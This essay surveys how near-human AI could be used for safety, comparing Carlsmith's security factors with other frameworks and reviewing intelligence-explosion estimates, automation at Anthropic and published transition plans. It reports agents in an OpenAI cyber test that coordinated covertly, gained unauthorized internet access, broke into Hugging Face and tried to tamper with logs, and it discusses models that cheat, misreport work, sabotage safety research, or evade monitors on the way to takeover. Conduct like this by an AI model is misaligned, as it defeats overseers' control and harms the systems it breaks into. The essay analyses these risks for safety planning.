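# Safety uses of early trustworthy AI beyond alignment research

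## Why the uses of early trustworthy AI matter

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Misalignment in today's chatbots is mostly a nuisance, and developers can correct it after it appears. A misaligned superintelligence might resist correction, and people could permanently lose control of it because they would have trouble even understanding what it was doing.

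Developers could try to work out how to align a superintelligence before anyone builds one. They would then have to rely on human researchers alone, and they could not test their solution on a real superintelligence until a mistake might be fatal. Alternatively, they could first align AI systems that are about as capable as skilled professionals and whose work people can still check, then use those systems to prepare for more capable AI. Some plans of this sort end in a handoff, in which AI systems take over nearly all safety work, the development of their successors and the strategic decisions.

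The best-known use of early trustworthy AI is automated alignment research, in which AI systems study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The same systems could also test other models for dangerous behavior, forecast the risk of the next training run, help rival governments verify a slowdown, or repair insecure software. In an essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats all of these as ways to apply AI labor (cognitive work by AI systems, limited by the compute available to run them) to the problem of misalignment. He considers automated alignment research the most important of them and gives it its own essay, but he mostly just lists the others.

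Some people reject the staged route altogether. As Carlsmith describes the opposing view, AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. He attributes a stricter version to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. As he understands their position, even ordinary human researchers are not up to the task, so the world first needs cognitively enhanced people, and probably a sustained global pause while it waits for them. Carlsmith grants that this may prove necessary. But he doubts that governments and companies could keep up such a pause, and he thinks it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

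### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith uses a toy model of a single AI developer. The developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range is the span of capability levels it can build and deploy safely. Safety problems arise when the frontier moves outside this range.

Suppose that, on an invented scale of capability, a developer's best model scores 100 and the developer knows how to keep models safe up to 120. Human researchers raise both figures by 10 points a year, so the margin stays at 20 points. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research while safety research stays at human speed, the best model gains 20 points a year and the safety limit gains 10, so the margin is gone after two years. If AI instead makes capabilities research ten times as fast, the margin is gone in less than three months.

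The developer in this example can use AI labor on safety too, so that the edge also moves by 20 points a year, or it can hold the frontier back. Either way, it has to know roughly where the edge is. If the edge is at 105 and the developer believes it is at 120, then at the doubled pace it will leave the safety range after six months, although it expected to have two years. Carlsmith calls these three abilities safety progress, capability restraint and risk evaluation. He also counts hardening the outside world as safety progress, because the same model is less dangerous when there is less for it to break into.

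AI labor creates a feedback loop, because more capable systems do better capabilities research and so produce still more capable systems. Carlsmith describes a second loop, in which people use safe AI labor for safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint, which gives them safe access to the next level of AI labor. His strategy is for the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

Left to themselves, developers will probably speed up the capabilities loop first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI research and development (R&D) is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and brings a large commercial advantage when automated. Some safety measures are also slower by nature. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture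 a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For R&D that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%, which left roughly seven-eighths of that compute for other work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

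The toy picture leaves out a lot. Real models have no single level of capability, and one that outperforms experts at hacking may still judge policy poorly. There are also several developers, and one company's caution does not keep its rivals inside their own safety ranges.

### The intelligence explosion

The stronger the capabilities loop, the faster the frontier could move. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a version driven by software alone. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately.

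Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate starts from the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) that OpenAI could generate in a day, which is about 10 trillion. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the range allows for error.

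Whether such a workforce would set off an explosion depends partly on how quickly good ideas run out. Economists who study innovation have a standard model for this, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in their supplement. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labor. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much additional labor speeds up progress, given that researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Under full automation the labor is itself a product of the software, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or, writing r for the ratio λ/β, when r is greater than 1. At exactly 1 the pace is constant, and below 1 progress fades.

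This ratio r is called the "returns to research effort". Chan and colleagues take their values from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, which is roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

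These figures are less certain than they look. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values of r below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill approximated research labor by counting authors on published papers. Their data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the apparent improvement in software may be the effect of more compute, which would make the estimates of r too high. Other gaps would make them too low. For example, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run. Chan and colleagues discuss all of these problems and add that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1.

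Compute may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion driven by software alone. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available imply that such an explosion cannot happen. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way. Training runs can also last three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Experts disagreed widely at a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records differing views on how likely a dramatic acceleration is, and some people see AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

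A value of r slightly below 1 would only partly reassure anyone planning to use AI labor on safety. Going from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions would itself speed up progress a great deal, and frontier AI could advance a long way before that progress slowed.

### How far the automation has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. As Mint describes it, the scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At level 4 Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5. The company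 rated itself from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to grade AI work carries risks.

Progress may not speed up even when AI leads a large share of the work, because the remaining human steps can delay the rest. The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), their uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times, and they roughly guessed that AI accounts for 80%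 of the acceleration.

The estimated doubling is based mainly on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, which covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders can do little to check whether AI caused the speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called those answers very weak evidence, and faster individual work does not speed up a whole company to the same degree.

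On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains this threshold as two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

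None of this amounts to an explosion yet. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, for what would count as self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems would have to keep progress accelerating without any outside growth in human labor or computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains had not reached that point, though newer systems were probably getting close. The doubling at Anthropic is consistent with this, because the company was still adding compute and its researchers were still in charge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by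 default increase further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that finding.

In the toy picture, one company's frontier now seems to be moving about twice as fast as before. A capability benchmark doesn't measure whether the company's safety range is also widening faster.

### What "early trustworthy AI" means

Early trustworthy AI is AI that comes before superintelligence, performs near human level in the relevant work, and is safe enough to rely on for that work. The definition depends on the task, so a model might qualify for finding software bugs but not for advising a government on whether to halt a training run.

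Carlsmith describes a related "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He suggests that it may begin at different capability levels for different uses, so AI might be able to help with coordination before it can help with alignment research. He is unsure whether developers will be able to use the sweet spot at all, or for long. Systems this capable could probably also advance AI capabilities rapidly if someone used them for that.

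Any plan that relies on trustworthy AI must justify the assumption that the systems can be trusted. Chan and colleagues note that current models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They also recount an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Defenders would want agents with these same skills to help secure the world's software.

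Carlsmith's worries include systems that selectively sabotage safety work while performing well elsewhere, and people who fail to draw out or correctly judge what a system can do. Monitoring is one response. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and an automated monitor checked every action before execution. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. That rate alone is not enough to tell whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed things.

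## How the main frameworks sort the safety uses

Authors group the safety uses of AI differently, mainly because they are trying to prevent different things. Carlsmith wants to stop people from losing control of AI. Others focus on every threat to humanity's survival, on the concentration of power, or on the few months for which a leading AI company could slow down without losing its lead. The grouping can affect how much money or computing power each use gets, since people may well divide these resources by category.

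### Four schemes and their purposes

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith calls safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint the three "security factors". He compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave, parts of which are covered in toxic slime that releases poison gas when anything touches it. Safety progress corresponds to a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation to a weak flashlight for finding it, and capability restraint to standing still until the way is clear.

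A developer can make safety progress by shaping an AI system's motivations, limiting the harm it could do if it misbehaved, or arranging its incentives so that it benefits from cooperating. Risk evaluation includes tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Capability restraint ranges from one company's caution to treaties and government enforcement. All three serve the goal of keeping control of AI, if necessary by giving up some of the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith adds a catch-all, "backdrop capacity", for how well a civilization functions in general, including its wealth, health, quality of public debate and institutions, and virtues such as prudence.

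Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, covers all existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity's prospects. It sorts AI applications by the step of dealing with such a threat that they help with. "Epistemic" applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking, help people identify the danger and a good strategy. "Coordination-enabling" applications, such as automated negotiation, help them agree on the strategy. "Risk-targeted" applications, such as automated alignment research, carry it out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that other applications could help indirectly. For example, AI that raised crop yields might make war less likely. But they guess that the most important applications fall into these three clusters.

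Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sorts technologies whether or not AI produces them. His *d/acc* (2025), named for his philosophy of decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, recommends building technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority. He divides defense into physical, biological, cyber and information defense, and in 2025 he added an axis from technologies for surviving to those for thriving. For example, Community Notes and Pol.is use similar ideas, but Community Notes, which lets users of a social network attach corrections to posts, was built for hostile surroundings. Pol.is, which helps large groups find points of agreement, suits people who are already fairly cooperative.

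The newest scheme is the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a proposal by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues for handling the arrival of superintelligence. Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt wrote the roadmap and call it a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months, and they list the work it should get from its AI systems. Safety research is the most important item. A separate category, "buying lead time", covers anything that lets the company slow down for longer before a rival overtakes it. AI systems could help persuade governments that extra time is worth the sacrifices it requires, reduce those sacrifices, or hold rivals back directly. The roadmap also lists better AI reasoning on philosophical and other hard-to-check questions, preparation for the handoff, and some specialized uses, including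 defending the outside world.

### The same applications in each scheme

The table shows where each of twelve applications falls in all four schemes. A dagger marks a placement that follows from a scheme's categories but isn't stated in the source for that exact application.

| Application | Carlsmith | Forethought | *d/acc* | *AI 2040* roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | Safety progress | Risk-targeted | No domain† | Safety research |
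| Formal verification of code (mathematical proof that software has no flaws of a given kind) | Safety progress | Risk-targeted† | Cyber defense† | Defense of the outside world† |
| Securing model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | Safety progress; restraint† | Risk-targeted | Cyber defense† | Safety research |
| Monitoring for new pathogens | Safety progress | Risk-targeted | Biological defense | Defense of the outside world† |
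| Detecting manipulation by AI | Safety progress | Epistemic† | Information defense† | Defense of the outside world† |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Risk evaluation | Epistemic† | No domain† | Safety research; buying lead time |
| Forecasting | Risk evaluation | Epistemic | Information defense† | Better AI reasoning† |
| Negotiation between rivals | Capability restraint | Coordination-enabling | Information defense† | Buying lead time† |
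| Treaty inspection | Capability restraint | Coordination-enabling | No domain† | Buying lead time |
| Shutting down a rival's AI project by force | Capability restraint | No cluster† | Contrary to its aims† | Buying lead time |
| Public fact-checking | Backdrop capacity† | Epistemic | Information defense | Better AI reasoning† |
| Help with philosophy | Backdrop capacity† | Epistemic | No domain† | Better AI reasoning |

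Treaty inspection falls outside Buterin's four domains because his original 2023 essay offered no specific way to slow down a dangerous technology. People in AI safety objected that d/acc's approach of speeding up good technologies would be enough only if powerful AI were decades away, and not if AI matched people in three years and far exceeded them three years later. Buterin found this the most convincing criticism of his essay and responded with proposals outside the four domains. He would make people legally liable for harm done with AI, and he suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it.

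If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. This is capability restraint, and it is hard to reconcile with decentralization because somebody has to control the cutoff. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all gave approval every week, which would divide control among those bodies but keep it central.

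Larsen and Greenblatt's framework can include many methods of restraint, but it groups them by result. It counts both inspections and missile strikes as ways to gain lead time, even though a rival has to agree to inspections and would presumably regard a missile strike as an act of war. Carlsmith also puts both under one heading, although he calls the military use one of the scariest applications on his list. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's coordination cluster separates them better, because it covers methods that help groups pursue shared goals. They still warn that coordination tools could help a small clique keep power, or help one side extort another with credible threats.

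### Defense as a category

Carlsmith counts defense of the outside world as safety progress, so a developer using his scheme can compare it with alignment research by asking which widens the developer's safety range more for the same amount of AI labor.

This placement also leaves out much of what Buterin values. He describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times as bad as Covid-19, but air filters, pocket virus detectors and voluntary masking end it within two months. No AI system caused this outbreak, and the filters would have worked as well if one had. In Carlsmith's scheme, such defenses count only to the extent that they would hamper a rogue AI. Buterin also wants protection that works without assuming "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His scheme therefore covers attacks by a government or an AI company, whereas Carlsmith's is about AI systems that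 escape human control.

Larsen and Greenblatt give defense little weight because there is little time for it. The company they describe will soon hand over to AI systems well beyond human level, and society cannot replace much software or build many vaccine factories in the months before that. They recommend only the easiest improvements. One *AI 2040 Plan A* author explains that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than Plan A, in which people would have many years with AI systems of about human level. Defense would have time to matter in those years, so how much weight an author gives it depends partly on how long they expect the period before superintelligence to last.

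Keeping defense separate from alignment research is useful in practice even if the only concern is misaligned AI. A few companies can do alignment research on their own computers, but defense depends on hospitals, utilities and software maintainers adopting what AI systems produce, and more AI labor does not necessarily make them adopt it faster.

### Whether general competence deserves focused effort

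Carlsmith doubts that people working on AI safety should concentrate on backdrop capacity, because its effect on the risk of losing control is so diffuse. He expects AI to improve backdrop capacity in many ways regardless, if AI has time to change the economy before superintelligence arrives. He also thinks AI could make it worse, especially if the transition is fast and disruptive.

Forethought's list puts epistemic tools first, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not rank their clusters, so the order need not mean they take the opposite view. They and Carlsmith disagree much less about single applications. For example, they class forecasting as an epistemic tool, while Carlsmith classes it as a form of risk evaluation and thinks it especially promising. A forecast gives a definite probability, so developers can check it against what happened and use the result to train and grade the system.

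The remaining disagreement is mostly about fact-checking for the general public and help with philosophy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want AI to help with philosophy so that humanity can avoid subtle but catastrophic moral errors. People could make such errors while keeping full control of their AI systems, so this use is largely outside the problem Carlsmith addresses. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest that a superintelligence with poor philosophical foundations might go badly wrong, which is closer to his concern.

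Carlsmith's doubt seems reasonable if the aim is only to avoid losing control of AI. A better-informed public might eventually elect governments that regulate AI more sensibly, but a company may have to decide about its next training run this month. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes a middle option of building AI advisers that make particular decision-makers wiser. An adviser for the people who approve training runs would affect the risk much more directly than better public debate would, and human judgment could make up for some of the adviser's weaknesses.

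### Do the categories fit the world?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that Carlsmith's essay is a good map of the debate about using AI for safety, but not of the problem itself. He was referring mainly to Carlsmith's list of reasons the approach might fail: people may be unable to judge the AI systems' work, the systems may sabotage it, or any system capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. Wentworth agreed that most of the objections he hears fall into these groups. But he thinks the objections people raise mostly reflect social dynamics, and that future AI systems may fail in ways hardly anyone is discussing. He granted that a map of the debate can still help people communicate.

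Carlsmith admitted that his series might lean too heavily on the existing debate, and asked which considerations the list had missed. The question is fair, because a list can be correct regardless of where its categories came from. But Wentworth's worry remains, because people can't answer the question with types of failure they haven't thought of yet.

Wentworth criticized the security factors on different grounds. The safety range could mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the most capable AI that it would deploy without disaster given its actual managers and deadlines. The second limit may be much lower. He also asked whose safety range and whose capability frontier the model covers, because humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its limit.

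The names of the three factors do not show whether a use of AI labor benefits one developer or all of them, and this difference matters a great deal. On the invented scale from before, suppose that company A's best model scores 100 and A can keep models safe up to 120. Company B's best model scores 110, but B is careless and its limit is 105, so it is already outside its safety range. If A's AI systems find a technique that raises A's limit to 140 and A keeps it secret, B is as dangerous as before. If A publishes the technique and B's limit also rises by 20 points, to 125, B is safe again. Repairing the software that a rogue model would attack also helps both companies, even if B never cooperates.

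Carlsmith replied to the charge that he overlooked other developers by saying he had already discussed the problem of many actors, and he had. In his earlier essay, he says each developer may take more risks for fear of falling behind. He defines a civilization's safety progress, evaluation and restraint as everything that determines how well each actor does, including published research, shared testing methods and the hardening of the outside world. He left out who evaluates the risk and how the results reach decision-makers because he thought the extra detail would complicate the framework too much.

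Wentworth also asked why Carlsmith treats the capability frontier and the safety range separately. This would make sense, he said, if the two were mostly independent or if most interventions moved only one of them, and he doubted both. Several applications in the table support him:

- Good security for model weights makes it harder for a model to escape, which widens the safety range. It also keeps the model away from rivals, which holds back their frontier.
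- A test measures risk, but Forethought points out that measures of performance tend to speed up the development of systems that score well on them.
- Better cybersecurity protects the world against rogue AI. Carlsmith notes that it could also weaken a form of restraint in which rival powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects with cyberattacks.

Carlsmith finds the separation natural because risk rises with capability and the ability to make AI safe has to keep up. His factors work well as a checklist of what has to go right, but less well for dividing a budget, because money spent on one factor can help or harm another. Wentworth did accept separating risk evaluation from the other two factors, since finding out about a problem is usually distinct from acting on it.

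### Is there a safety feedback loop?

Carlsmith's strategy depends on a safety loop that can outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. One objection is that safety has no such loop, or only a weaker one. AI systems may be less useful for safety research than for capabilities research, and companies have more commercial reason to fund capabilities research, so each advance in AI could leave safety further behind. If so, only something like a halt would give safety an advantage.

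The toy model shows that the two loops do differ. Let A be the capability of a developer's best model and S the upper limit of its safety range. If AI labor does the research, the speed of progress on both depends on A:

dA/dt = f(A) and dS/dt = g(A)

Capabilities research can accelerate by itself because A appears on both sides of the first equation, but safety research can't, because S appears only on the left of the second. Suppose the developer keeps its best model at 100 and its AI systems raise the safety limit from 120 by 20 points a year. The limit reaches 140 after one year and 160 after two, but the rate never increases. To get faster safety research, the developer has to build a better model, which means letting the capabilities loop run for a while. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that heavy reliance on restraint stalls the feedback in his safety loop. Safety work that lets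 people trust an existing model with more tasks is a partial exception, because they get more useful labor from the same model.

So the safety loop cannot keep accelerating on its own, as the capabilities loop might, but safety work could still keep up if enough labor went into it. Suppose a company runs AI systems equivalent to 60,000 researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person, and it assigns a fifth of them to safety. In two months, that fifth could do as much work as 12,000 people do in about eight years. But this assumes that the systems honestly try to do the work well, that people can recognize good results, and that the research does not have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Carlsmith himself worries that the abilities needed for safety work may arrive much later than those needed to automate capabilities research.

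There is a little evidence on where AI labor goes. In Anthropic's estimates from July 2026, safety's share of compute was about twice as large for AI-run R&D as for all R&D, so at that company, at least, AI systems did not shift the balance further toward capabilities. But safety's share was small in both cases, and the estimates measure compute, not progress.

The objection is weaker against the uses that restrain the capabilities loop. A method that lets two governments check each other's data centers only has to work well enough for both to rely on it, even if it doesn't improve at an accelerating rate. It can then slow the development of systems that would otherwise outpace safety research. People who expect safety to gain on capabilities only through a halt could therefore still want AI labor for inspection and negotiation. But that labor would help them less if governments can already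 stop AI development and lack only the will, and Carlsmith says it is unclear how much AI labor could do in that case.

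## Which uses the published transition plans depend on

Several people and companies have published plans for the transition to superintelligence, and the longer plans give AI systems dozens of jobs. A plan depends on AI for a given kind of work if it could not reach its goal with people doing that work at their own pace, without any help from AI.

This removes only the AI labor, and people can still do the work. For example, a treaty on AI needs inspectors, but it does not depend on AI for inspection if human inspectors are good enough. The difference matters because some plans rely heavily on slowing AI development but hardly at all on using AI systems to slow it.

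### Plans A to D

Before he co-wrote the AI 2040 roadmap, Greenblatt (2025) sorted scenarios by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, because more will gives people more lead time to spend on safety. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has two to nine months, which it spends on safety before a fast and possibly slapdash handoff. In Plan D, the company gives safety little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute. Greenblatt added a Plan E, in which almost nobody is trying and the main task is to create political will.

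He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He also concluded that people should mostly work on making Plans C and D go better.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, uses the same letters with some changes. In its Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI program to widen its own lead. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. It also includes a Plan S, an indefinite halt.

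Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement. The table gives his median estimates, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), assuming someone attempts each plan from early 2029. "Takeoff" is the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world. The last column shows the range across five authors.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
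|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2 years (cyberattacks only) or 3 years (physical attacks) | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses up some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has very little confidence in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely to happen. They disagree about how bad it would be. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, and Greenblatt gives 55%.

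### AI 2040: Plan A

In the scenario, the US president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why the authors find this believable. China shares many of the American worries about AI, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, and he speaks only for himself.

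During the first year, companies stop all new training runs but keep running their existing models. The owners of large data centers and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Research restarts in 2030 under joint rules that make nearly all of it public. AI systems then improve until they match the top human experts in every field in 2035, when governments pause further gains. Superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

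The authors expect the slowdown to become fragile, so they do not want it to last forever. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. He also reports an estimate that about 1.5% of existing AI chips would escape tracking. A government that secretly trained AI on those chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until anyone with a few hidden supercomputers could do it.

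People therefore have to solve alignment before the deal breaks down, and they rely on AI labor to do it. During the pause, billions of AI systems at the level of top experts work on the problem. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years. Some of these systems may be misaligned, so the early research aims at AI that people can trust to do good alignment research rather than fake it. If AI systems could not do alignment research at all, Plan A would only give human researchers an extra decade, and it would probably miss its goal unless alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

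The scenario also depends on AI systems monitoring one another. Systems from other companies and countries watch everything the researchers' AI systems do and report suspicious behavior to people. People could not read the output of billions of systems, so without AI monitors they would have to run far fewer. They would then lose most of the alignment research, so monitoring is almost as essential.

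The plan depends much less on AI to enforce the slowdown. The deal begins about six years before AI reaches the level of top experts, and its first tools are sales records, human inspectors and devices fitted to data centers. Alexander expects the monitoring devices to take one or two years to develop. Even the fallback depends mostly on where the data centers are. According to Hamamoto, China would build new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could seize or destroy them if the deal collapsed. AI could help find hidden chips or design better monitoring, which would make the deal last longer, but the governments could start without it.

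It is harder to judge how much the plan depends on AI advice to governments and voters. Alexander says the plan relies on AI forecasters and similar advisers to create the political will for its other reforms. These reforms are drastic, and voters would have to support the slowdown during a large economic change. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, while the government pays every American adult a share of the income from AI. People might manage with human advisers and ordinary politics, but the deal would be more likely to collapse early.

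Trustworthy AI advisers can't help with the first political step, however, because the president has to propose the deal before they exist. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will connect AI with China by 2028, let alone accept the idea of a race to superintelligence. The commenter thinks a government that did accept that idea would be more likely to take over the AI companies.

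Plan A leaves years for defense but also for misuse, because it predicts that people everywhere will have access to very capable AI. Alexander gives the example of someone using the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon. In the scenario, governments limit this risk mainly by confining AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor. AI-designed vaccines and software repairs would add protection, but the plan's success does not obviously depend on them.

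### The roadmap for a responsible leading company

Larsen and Greenblatt wrote their roadmap for Plan C, in which nobody has negotiated an international slowdown and the responsible company has only its own short lead to work with. They divide the company's work into four phases.

The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI makes research labor at the company more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. The plan predicts that until then AI will pose no major existential risk by itself, but will also do little to speed up safety work.

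In the second phase, AI becomes useful for safety and also more dangerous. The company keeps building more capable models while using its current ones for safety research and other work on its list, such as gaining lead time. Getting good work out of the models takes separate effort, because developers can easily train AI only on problems with clear answers, which much safety research lacks.

The third phase is a pause in building more capable models. By default it starts at Min-H, short for "minimum handoff", the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work. A Min-H system must at least be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. The term refers only to capability, so a Min-H system might be badly misaligned. The company uses the pause to make sure that the systems it will rely on are not badly misaligned.

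In the fourth phase, after the handoff, the AI systems now in charge have to keep their successors safe while staying ahead of competitors or finding a way to stop them. They will need some of the company's lead to do this, so the company should not use all of it on the pause.

Larsen and Greenblatt recommend waiting until Min-H to pause because better AI can do more safety research per month, and researchers learn more by studying systems closer to the ones they worry about. A company that paused a year earlier would use up its lead while its AI systems were still poor researchers. The argument holds only if the risk before Min-H is low compared with the risk afterwards.

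There are exceptions. A company with a very long lead could pause sooner and still have enough time at Min-H. A company whose rivals depend on stealing its models could also slow down early without losing much of its lead, because the rivals would slow down too. A company might instead go past Min-H if its AI systems were too weak to do the research quickly enough and it could still trust its safeguards. Larsen and Greenblatt doubt that this would often help, because they expect the main limit to be people's ability to understand and check the work.

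AI labor could let the company do much more safety research during the pause. In one estimate, the roadmap assumes that if AI multiplies the speed of labor in capabilities research by *x*, it multiplies the speed of safety research by *x*^0.6. Larsen's 80% range for the speedup in AI research at Min-H is 5 to 100 times, which would make safety research about 2.6 to 16 times as fast. A six-month pause would then produce as much safety research as people could do alone in about 16 months to 8 years. The upper end is probably too high, since the roadmap also predicts that safety research will fall somewhat further behind as AI improves.

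Plan C therefore fails the test for alignment research, unless the problem is easy enough to solve in six months. It probably fails for testing too. The company needs tests to recognize when it has reached Min-H and to judge whether a handoff would go well. Larsen and Greenblatt think building these tests and experimental setups could be most of the difficulty, so the company can hardly leave that work to people alone.

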